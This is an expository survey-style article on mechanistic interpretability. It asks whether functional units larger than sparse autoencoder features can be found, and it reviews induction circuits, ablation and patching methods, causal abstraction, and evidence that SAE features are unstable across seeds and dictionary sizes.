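# Finding functional structure in neural networks above the level of sparse autoencoder features

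## Features, circuits and what "higher-level" means

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. Training, rather than a programmer, sets a network's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output), so researchers have to study the trained network to find out what its parts do. They do not agree on what the parts are. For several years the most popular candidate has been the feature, a direction in the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output) that is active on a recognisable kind of input. Researchers usually find features with sparse autoencoders, which produce thousands or even millions of them.

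A catalogue that long is hard to use as an explanation, so some researchers look for larger functional units, meaning groups of features, components or weight directions that do one job together. They can look for these units in the activations, in the loss landscape (the model's error as a function of its weights), and in the history of training.

### Components and the residual stream

A language model takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives, at every position, a score called a logit to each token that might come next. Training lowers the loss, a penalty that is large when the model gave little probability to the token that did come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the standard way to picture a transformer's insides comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position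 carries a long vector, the residual stream, which begins as a plain encoding of the token. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). These are the model's components. A component reads from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and writes to it by adding a result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, put one layer's work as

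$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads have added their part. The stream at any depth is therefore the original token encoding plus the sum of everything earlier components wrote.

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can remove one contribution and see what changes, which is called ablation. A vector stays in the stream until a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 9 can use the output of a head in layer 2. Each head reads from and writes to a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can have no effect on each other, or one can read exactly what the other wrote.

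Only attention heads move information between positions, while MLPs process each position separately. A head computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it can attend to, and puts most of its attention on positions whose keys match the query. It then copies information from those positions, called the value, into the current position. Separate weight matrices determine where a head attends and what it copies.

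### Checkpoints, seeds and the Pythia models

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. A seed sets the random starting point and data order of a training run, so using several seeds gives independently trained copies of the same design. Researchers can compare checkpoints to find out when a structure appeared, but they need several seeds to find out whether it would have appeared with a different starting point and data order.

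Much of the work on training history uses Pythia, a family of 16 models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for this kind of study. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. The Pile (2021) is a public collection of 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources, including web pages, Wikipedia and books. Within each version, all the models saw the same data in the same order, about 300 billion tokens. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every thousand steps after that. The smallest model has 48 attention heads (6 layers of 8) and the 1-billion-parameter model has 128, few enough for a person to look at each one. The 12-billion-parameter model has 1,440.

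Later work has extended the Pythia suite. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) uses Pythia models as small as 14 million parameters. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs, bringing five of the sizes up to ten seeds each. A shared data order makes different sizes easy to compare, but with only one run per size, researchers cannot tell whether a result is a reliable product of training or depends on the starting point. Performance, representations and weights were largely stable across the seeds, with some exceptions.

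### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Neurons, the individual coordinates of an MLP's inner layer, are poor units for analyzing a network because many of them respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network stores more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap slightly.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a neural network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it represented more than two, with some interference between them.

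Packing features this way is useful only if they are rarely active at the same time. Suppose the five directions have length 1 and are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the readings along the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and replacing negative numbers with zero (a step called ReLU) leaves feature 1 at 0.69 and the rest at zero, which identifies the right feature but understates its strength. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, each reads 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, reads 0.62. The same two steps then leave both active features at zero and feature 2 at 0.31.

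Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can have several meanings even when a network has no more features than neurons, and that methods that assume superposition can return sensible-looking features even when there is no superposition.

Those methods start from an assumption: if an activation is a sum of a few feature directions out of a large stock, one can try to learn the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that does this. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $c$, and a decoder adds the features back up, each in proportion to its strength:

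$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{\top}c .$$

The rows of $M$ are the features, each of length 1. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert c\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths times a constant $\alpha$ that the researcher picks. There are usually more features than dimensions. Pythia-70M's stream has 512 dimensions, so a ratio of two gives a dictionary of 1,024 features.

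For example, a dictionary with the three features $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ can reconstruct the activation $x = (1.2, 1.6)$ exactly with strengths of either $(1.2, 1.6, 0)$ or $(0, 0, 2)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.28 for the first and 0.20 for the second, so training favours the second, which uses only one feature. However, lowering that feature's strength from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 of error and reduces the penalty by 0.005, so the best solution under this objective slightly understates how active the feature is. Later designs avoid this, for instance by fixing how many features may be active and dropping the penalty.

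Cunningham and colleagues, working mainly on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, found a feature that is active almost only on apostrophes. Ablating it lowered the score of the token "s" more than that of any other token, as expected of a feature that helps to write "let's". Two other features in the study also respond to apostrophes, one in words like "we'll" and the other in words like "don't". Researchers disagree about whether features like these are the network's own parts or partly products of the method.

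### How a circuit works: "the cat ... the cat"

Explaining a behaviour requires knowing what passes between the features or components involved, as well as which ones they are. A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that carries out a particular computation. The best-known example in language models is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Elhage and colleagues worked out how it operates in 2021, using a two-layer model with attention heads and no MLPs.

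After the text "the cat sat down, and later the cat", the word to predict is "sat". At every position, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and writes a mark into the stream recording what that token was. The mark at "sat" is in effect "the token before this one was *cat*". When the model reaches the second "cat", a head in the next layer forms a query from the current token and compares it with keys formed from the marks. The query for "cat" matches the position of "sat", which carries the mark for "cat". The head attends there and copies the identity of the token it finds, which raises the logit of "sat".

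The circuit needs the mark because a head that only compared tokens would match the second "cat" with the first and copy "cat", which doesn't help predict the next token. The circuit also needs two layers because the second head has to read what the first has written. The one-layer models in the same study had no induction heads.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into a test that works on models of any size. They show the model a repeated string of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). The definition covers only the second head's behaviour, so a head can pass without anyone having traced the first. An induction head is one component of an induction circuit, which includes at least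 two components and the connection between them.

To find out how much the circuit does in real models, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as the fall in loss from early to late in a passage, as the model has more text to draw on. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mostly correlational for large models.

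*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports an experiment on the connection between the two heads. It took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from a partly trained model and added it to an untrained copy, whose later heads were still random. The highest prefix-matching score among those later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect is small, but it appeared in heads that had not been trained, which fits the idea that the previous-token marks come first and later heads can already use them.

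### Three senses of "higher-level"

When people call a functional unit higher-level than a feature, they can mean at least three things, and they often switch between them.

"Higher-level" may mean that the unit is coarser, covering many features or components at once. A group of the three apostrophe features, for example, would be coarser than any one of them.

"Higher-level" may mean more abstract, in that the structure covers inputs that look different on the surface but play the same role. The induction circuit is already somewhat abstract, since the same two heads handle "the cat" and a string of random tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes more abstract "concept-level" induction heads, which copy whole words or meanings. These heads matter for tasks such as translating a word, while ordinary induction heads are vital for repeating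 nonsense exactly. When the ordinary heads were ablated, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

"Higher-level" may also mean that a unit is more explanatory, so that a short description in terms of it predicts what the model will do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal.

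A unit can be coarse without explaining anything. For example, ablating the whole third layer of Pythia-70M, which has eight heads and an MLP, would very likely increase the loss on court opinions, computer code and recipes. This would show that layer 3 matters, but that isn't enough to predict which word the model will get wrong in a given sentence. Sharkey and colleagues argue more generally that layers are too coarse to be a network's natural parts; single heads do not serve well either, because they too can have several unrelated functions.

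The induction circuit can have as few as two components, compared with the layer's nine, and can be described in one sentence: it finds what followed the current token last time and predicts it again. From this description, we can predict that a model shown "blick dax" and, some lines later, "blick" will favour "dax", even though it probably never saw that pair in training. We can also predict what an ablation should leave unchanged, which makes the description much easier to disprove if it is wrong. For example, the model can predict "Obama" after "Barack" without an earlier occurrence in the text. In the small models of the 2021 study, the direct path from token encoding to output helps produce this prediction, so most of the tendency should survive the loss of an induction head.

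A unit can also be higher-level in one sense but not in another. The first apostrophe feature is a single direction tied to a single character, so it is fine-grained and concrete, yet it predicts something definite about the next token. A concept-level induction head is abstract although it is just one component. Any clustering algorithm can return larger groups, whether or not the network contains them. So grouping forty heads into five families establishes only the first sense, coarseness, and the other two need separate evidence.

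### The question

Does studying the loss landscape or training history reveal functional units that are higher-level in the more demanding senses? Does it reveal any that feature-based methods miss?

There is some reason to hope that weights and training history can reveal functional structure that SAEs miss. A standard SAE learns from activations at one place in one finished model, without access to the weights that produced them or a record of how those weights developed. Sharkey and colleagues list this among its limits, since it decomposes a mechanism's inputs and outputs but not the mechanism itself. The loss landscape describes how loss varies with the weights, and researchers can measure how tightly the loss constrains them, for example with the local learning coefficient. Training history has already given one strong hint of structure. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads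 form within a short window early in training, when the loss curve shows a bump and in-context learning improves sharply. Parts that form together may therefore belong to the same functional structure. Sharkey and colleagues name both a developmental view of training and singular learning theory, the mathematics behind the local learning coefficient, as possible foundations for finding a network's real parts, but in early 2025 they judged that nobody had yet properly connected such theories to interpretability.

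Recovering known structure and finding structure that SAE features miss require different evidence. Researchers found the induction circuit by reading weights and attention patterns, before anyone had used an SAE to find features in a language model, so a new method that recovers it has matched a known answer but not discovered anything new. SAE features can miss structure in two ways. A dictionary may lack features for some job the network does, or it may contain all of them but not show that they work together. Evidence of the first would be more damaging to feature-based methods. Most of the direct evidence comes from models with between 3 million and about 1 billion parameters, small enough for someone to check every attention head.

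## How interventions test a claimed functional unit

Suppose a method groups five attention heads into one functional unit. Heads can be active on the same inputs and form at the same point in training without working together. A researcher gets stronger evidence by changing what these heads write to the residual stream and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

### What each intervention replaces

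The standard interventions all run the model on an input, overwrite the output of some components partway through, and let the rest of the computation continue. Barez and colleagues write the effect on an input $x$ as

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the model, $S$ is the set of components, $\tilde{h}$ is the replacement and $M$ is a score. A common score is the lead, meaning the logit of the right next token minus the logit of a wrong one.

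Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This is simple, but the output often has a constant part that later layers depend on, and zero ablation removes that too. This can put the residual stream in a state that never occurred in training, which may cause some of the damage. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs, which keeps the constant part and removes only what is specific to the current input.

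Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it gave on a second input, which the researcher chooses to differ in one respect. In the earlier example, "the cat sat down, and later the cat", the researcher could change the first "cat" to "dog". The previous-token head would then mark "sat" as following "dog". If patching that head's output into the original run lowers the lead of "sat", the head carries information about which animal came first. Zero ablation cannot show this, because it removes everything the head does.

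Path patching makes the replacement on only one connection, so the induction head receives the "dog" version of the mark while every other component receives the original. If the lead falls about as far as before, most of the effect passes through that connection.

A fall in the score shows that the behaviour depends on the component, on those inputs and with that replacement. It doesn't show that the component does the work, since ablating an early head can starve a later one. If the score doesn't fall, the component may be idle, but something else may also have covered for it. (These are all interventions on a finished model; one can also intervene earlier, by changing the training data.)

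### Two heads that cover for each other

In a hypothetical model that chooses between two tokens, only heads A and B favour the correct one. If the correct token's logit exceeds the other's by $d$, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-d})$. In the first arrangement, the heads are duplicates, and each always adds 3 to $d$. In the second, A adds 4, and B is a backup that adds 3 only when A is removed.

| | Nothing ablated | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated |
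|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates: lead | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Duplicates: loss | 0.002 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.693 |
| Backup: lead | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Backup: loss | 0.018 | 0.049 | 0.018 | 0.693 |

When two parts are duplicates, ablating either one raises the loss by about 0.046, while ablating both raises it by 0.69, more than seven times the sum of the individual effects. But the same ablations reduce the correct answer's logit lead by 3, 3 and 6, so the effects simply add and the redundancy disappears. The two measures differ because the loss is nearly flat when the model is already confident, so the first removal barely changes it. Since redundancy depends on the measure, anyone who claims that two parts are redundant has to specify which one they used.

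The backup arrangement looks redundant on either scale. Ablating A lowers the lead by only 1 because B compensates, an effect called self-repair or the Hydra effect. This needs no special mechanism. B might be in a later layer, where its output depends on whether A's contribution is already in the stream. A later component that normally suppresses the leading token could produce the same pattern by suppressing it less when the lead shrinks. A researcher can measure A's direct contribution by ablating A while keeping B's output fixed at its ordinary value. The lead then falls by the full 4.

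A ranking of heads by single ablation would therefore put A near the bottom and B at zero, although together they perform the whole function. This problem can get worse as units get larger, and a later case involves eight redundant heads in Pythia-1B. There are too many possible groups to test them all. The 48 heads of Pythia-70M form 1,128 pairs but about 377 million groups of eight, and the heads of Pythia-1B form about 1.4 trillion groups of eight. Methods that propose groups would therefore be useful, whether they draw on the loss landscape or something else, though each proposal still needs a joint ablation to support it.

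### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers judge a circuit by three properties, and the backup pair shows how they differ.

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is set to replacement values. A circuit consisting only of head A is faithful, since it gives the full lead of 4 with B ablated.

A circuit is complete if nothing outside it can also perform the same task. To test this, researchers remove the same parts from the circuit and the full model, then compare the results. Removing A leaves a lead of 0 in the circuit {A} but 3 in the full model, so {A} is incomplete. The circuit {A, B} passes the test.

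A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. A part usually counts as necessary if it matters after some set of other parts is removed. Requiring each part to matter while all the others are present would be too strict, because it would exclude a part B that matters only once part A is removed.

Papers use terms such as completeness and faithfulness differently. Barez and colleagues define a circuit's completeness as the share of the behaviour it accounts for, and they note that a circuit often counts as faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient. By their measures, the circuit {A} is 100% sufficient, because the lead stays at 4 when only A is active. It is only 25% necessary, because ablating A reduces the lead by a quarter. They report that circuits in practice are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance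 in behaviour.

Redundancy also causes problems for automatic circuit searches. ACDC, a widely used algorithm, works backwards from the output, patches each connection in turn and deletes it if the score barely changes. Suppose it ignores changes in the lead smaller than 1.5. It then deletes whichever of A and B it tests first and keeps the other. The survey lists this sensitivity to order among ACDC's weaknesses. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effect of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass, but it extrapolates from the slope of the score. In the duplicates example, extrapolating from the slope of the loss predicts that removing both heads will raise the loss by about 0.015, but the actual increase is 0.69.

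### Matching a network to an algorithm

Ablation can show that a group of parts matters, but a claim about a functional unit is usually about what the group computes. Researchers can test such a claim with causal abstraction, a framework for checking whether a network and a simpler algorithm respond in the same way to matching interventions.

For example, the sentence "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The test has four steps.

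1. State an algorithm. Here it has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was the first or the second person named, and it answers with the other person.
2. Map the variable to a part of the network, for instance a few directions in the residual stream at one layer.
3. Run the network on another sentence, "Omar and Lena found a coin, and Omar gave it to". Copy the chosen part of its activations into the run on the first sentence.
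4. Compare the answer with what the algorithm predicts. Its variable now holds "first person named", so on the first sentence it should answer "Kristi".

The test is demanding because neither sentence leads to "Kristi" on its own. Copying the second sentence's answer would give "Lena", and a swap with no effect would leave "Juana". Researchers repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs and report the share of correct predictions, called interchange intervention accuracy.

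One variable may correspond to several parts of a network together. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) analyze a small network that compares four binary inputs in pairs. Two hidden units handle the first pair, $H_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $H_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. The variable "are $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal?" corresponds to whether the two units have the same value. Suppose the first pair is (0, 0) in one run, so both units are 0, and (0, 1) in a second run, so $H_1$ is 0 and $H_2$ is 1. Copying only $H_1$ from the second run into the first changes nothing, because it is 0 in both. Copying both units makes the rest of the network proceed as if the first pair were unequal, as the algorithm predicts. An experiment on single neurons could easily miss that the unit of explanation here is the pair.

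Causal scrubbing, a related method, replaces activations in ways that should not change the network's behaviour if the claim about the unit is correct. For example, if a head records only the previous token, then replacing its output with its output from another text where the previous token was the same should leave the behaviour intact.

### What passing the tests proves

Several incompatible explanations can pass the same intervention test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is 1). The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for them to enumerate every circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways. They also tested two candidate algorithms.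 Both could be mapped onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy, in 159 ways in total.

When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This gives some hope for language models, which learn many tasks. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to go away at scale.

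Their own first reply is the pragmatic one that an explanation may be good enough if it lets us predict and control behaviour, even if it isn't the only one that does. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things and predict the same results. I would accept this reply for a claim such as "ablating these heads will stop the model repeating text", but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the heads are the network's real parts.

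The choice of mapping also matters. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies tests that re-express the activations in new coordinates and then swap some of those coordinates. Researchers usually train this re-expression, called an alignment map, so that the swaps make the network give the algorithm's answers. The paper proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm fits every network that solves the task. Roughly, the activations still contain all the information about the input, so a flexible enough map can compute the right answer itself and write in an activation that produces it.

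They found the same thing in practice, using Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters and the task of naming the recipient. With flexible maps, the algorithm almost perfectly fitted even randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing. By contrast, the accuracy of linear maps in the 410-million-parameter model rose over training roughly as the model's own performance did. The flexible map also failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from its training data. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalization and prediction.

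Restricting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a thought experiment in which a language model is given an extra neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. The neuron's value might be −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", while another direction, which controls the verb, is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. An experimenter takes two sentences with singular subjects and copies only the activation along the diagonal between these two directions from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence. The sentences differ by 4 on the gender neuron, and the diagonal splits this into a change of 2 in each direction. The verb direction therefore goes from −1 to +1, and the model writes "are" instead of "is". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the model never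 uses the gender neuron. The paper also reports that a standard search with linear maps found such spurious features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

Some researchers don't regard this kind of result as fatal, because an intervention can be useful for prediction and control even if it works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. But a claim about a functional unit includes its location. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in the network each variable is represented. Locating the variables requires a further step, assigning each one its own separate block of the network.

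Faithfulness scores also depend on the replacement values. Suppose a circuit contributes 3 to a lead of 4 and the rest of the model contributes 1. Zero ablation replaces the rest's contribution with 0, so the circuit scores 75%. Mean ablation replaces it with its average, say 0.8, which gives 95%. Patching replaces it with its value on an altered prompt, say −1, which gives 50%. All three scores are valid, but they use different baselines. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the replacement method, and a ranking of circuits that changes with the method is weak evidence about which circuit is more faithful.

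### What the benchmarks show

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods on shared tasks. One track scores how faithful circuits are over a range of sizes, so a method can't win by doing well at only one size. The best methods on this track estimated effects from gradients or learned which parts to remove. The other track tests how well methods locate a given variable in a network. Methods trained with labels did best, and SAE features were no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations. This counts against SAE features as ready-made variables on those tasks, but it doesn't show that some larger unit would do better.

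*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports gains in the circuit track from combining several methods and from filtering out components with unstable contributions. It also reports large improvements from non-linear methods in the variable track. Because flexible maps can also succeed on untrained models, those improvements need checking against untrained copies before they are taken as evidence of a better understanding of the network. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues use *MIB* as a main example of standardised causal testing, but complain that the field lacks common standards and often leaves out simple baselines.

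### A checklist for larger units

A claim that several parts form one functional unit should pass four checks.

- Held-out inputs: the effect should appear on inputs that played no part in finding the group or training a map, preferably with new names, words or sentence forms. If there is a trained map, an untrained copy of the model should fail the same test.
- Random groups of equal size: ablating eight heads usually does some harm whichever eight they are. The proposed group should do more harm to the behaviour in question than random groups do, ideally ones drawn from the same layers, and comparatively little to other behaviours.
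- Joint ablation: the researcher should ablate the whole group as well as each member, state the replacement values and the scale, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the single ones.
- A prediction made before the test: it should name the inputs that will suffer, those that won't, and the answer a swap should produce. With so many explanations able to fit results already in hand, a correct forecast is worth more than another good fit.

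## What sparse autoencoders find, and larger units built from their features

Researchers can build larger functional units from attention heads or SAE features, and most attempts in large models have started from features. Units built from features depend on which features the SAE learned, so if those features depend partly on the dictionary's size or random initialization, the units will too.

### Splitting, absorption and dictionary size

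When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, it often learns several narrower features in place of one feature from the smaller SAE. For example, a feature for punctuation might be replaced by one for commas, one for full stops and one for closing brackets. This is called feature splitting, and it is only a small problem by itself, since a finer description can be as accurate as a coarse one.

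Absorption is a more serious problem, because a feature that looks general fails to activate in some cases it should cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features that track a word's first letter, which is known for every token. They found features that were active on most words beginning with a given letter but inactive on some seemingly arbitrary exceptions. On those words, a narrower feature for the particular word represented the first letter instead.

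The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation on "lion" is the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for "starts with L" and one for "lion". Two separate features reconstruct it with a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same activation with a strength of 1.41, so training to reduce the penalty favors it. The letter feature is then active on "lamp" but not on "lion". A researcher who ablated it to see whether the model uses first letters would find no effect on "lion" and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model doesn't use the first letter there. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not solve the problem.

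In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs of different sizes share one underlying set of units by moving features one at a time from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some features lowered the reconstruction error, which means the smaller SAE had been missing something. Others raised it because they overlapped with features already there. The larger SAE therefore partly redescribed what the smaller one had covered, and no size stood out as the right one.

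### The same data with a different seed

An SAE starts from random weights, so researchers can keep the language model fixed and vary only the SAE's random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) did this on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. Each feature in these SAEs has separate encoder and decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

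Only 42% of features passed. In Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, 30% passed, using dictionaries of about 131,000 features. Adding more seeds helped slowly. With nine SAEs of the Pythia model, about 35% of one SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and predictions of its activity based on its written description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of about 0.10.

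The size of the effect depends on the SAE's design. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that SAE training was robust to a change of seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite it among earlier work on GPT-2 in which more than 90% of features recurred. Those dictionaries were smaller and used the older ReLU design with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found that design more stable than TopK, which fixes the number of active features, even at equal sparsity. Longer training raised the overlap, but larger dictionaries lowered it, which is evidence against the idea that SAEs will converge on a single set of features as they scale.

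The best reply to this result is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). It estimates how likely each feature is to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare surface forms. But groups of unstable features could cover the same few dimensions in every run, even though they divided those dimensions differently, so they were more than noise.

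For example, suppose three features of one SAE point along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, and the corresponding features of a second SAE point along $(2/3, 2/3, -1/3)$, $(-1/3, 2/3, 2/3)$ and $(2/3, -1/3, 2/3)$. These also have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, so they span the same space. But no feature in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so a threshold of 0.7 would count all six as unshared. In cases like this, both SAEs recover the same subspace through different individual features, which is a reason to look for units larger than a feature.

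Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, attribute this to the training objective, which does not account for the layers before and after the one an SAE reconstructs. They treat the passage from layer to layer as a process unfolding in time and prove that, under certain assumptions, one can recover the eigenvalues of a linear operator describing this process, regardless of the coordinates used. However, the corresponding directions were worse than principal components at predicting the effects of ablation on a standard language task. The method also classed two copies of one architecture, trained from different seeds, as distinct. Its results were more reproducible but harder to interpret, and any method based on the loss landscape could face the same trade-off.

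### Untrained networks and practical tasks

Researchers often grade SAE features automatically. One language model describes a feature from passages on which it is active, and a second model uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. The feature's score depends on how accurate those predictions are. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to SAE features from Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings the scores were similar to those for the trained models.

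This can happen because even a random network turns each token into a distinctive vector, so an SAE can learn a feature that is active only on the token "cat". "The word *cat*" describes that feature very well, although the network has learned nothing about cats. Defenders of SAEs can fairly answer that the control discredits only the score, and that the features of trained models may be more abstract. But a high average score is no longer evidence that an SAE has found parts of a learned computation. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine baseline.

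The usual averages count every feature equally, which also hides flaws in the features that contribute most to the activity on an input. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured each feature's dominance, its share of the total strength of all active features on an input. If three features are active at strengths 3, 1 and 1, the first has a dominance of 0.6. Across hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the total strength on each input, though they made up at most 0.25% of the dictionary. Dominant features were generally less interpretable and more redundant than the rest, and a researcher tracing a circuit will encounter them repeatedly. Sparser SAEs also tended to have more dominant features. In GPT-2 small, this held for 17 of 18 combinations of dictionary width and design. Extra sparsity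 may therefore concentrate activity in a few features that mix concepts, instead of separating those concepts.

SAEs have also disappointed on practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained classifiers on 113 datasets, including conditions that should have favoured SAEs, such as scarce or mislabelled data. Adding classifiers built on SAE features to those trained on raw activations brought no consistent gain. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). Simple probes on the activations detected harmful requests better than SAE features did, and the team made SAE research a lower priority. These findings agree with results on the *MIB* benchmark, where SAE features located variables no better than ordinary dimensions did.

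Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make the main defence of SAEs in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. If a researcher already has labelled examples of a concept, a classifier trained on them has an obvious advantage. An SAE needs no labels and can turn up candidate concepts that nobody thought to look for. This distinction is fair, and the search for larger functional units is also a search for unknown structure. SAE features still need testing, much as Paulo and Belrose suggest when they call an SAE's output a useful decomposition and not a universal list of what the model uses.

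### Groups of features

Leask and colleagues built one kind of larger structure by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE rewrites each feature's direction as a sum of a few more widely shared directions. For instance, it decomposed a feature for Einstein into directions related to science, fame and Germany. This result is evidence against the idea that SAE features are indivisible. The meta-SAE also recovers relations that a flat dictionary leaves out, since the Einstein feature shares a direction with features for other scientists.

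In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) clustered features by how often they were active in the same stretch of text. One cluster contained features for mathematics and computer code. Features in the same cluster also tended to point in similar directions, more than chance would predict, even though the clustering did not use direction. Still, features can be active on the same documents because those documents all contain code, without contributing to any shared computation. The clustering therefore shows that features form larger groups, perhaps by topic, but not that each group has a function.

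In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) clustered SAE features by direction and found a group whose activations arranged the days of the week in a circle. No single feature in the group represents the circle. They then intervened on a circular representation in larger models answering questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and found that the models used it to calculate the answer. This supports the view that the group has a function its individual features lack.

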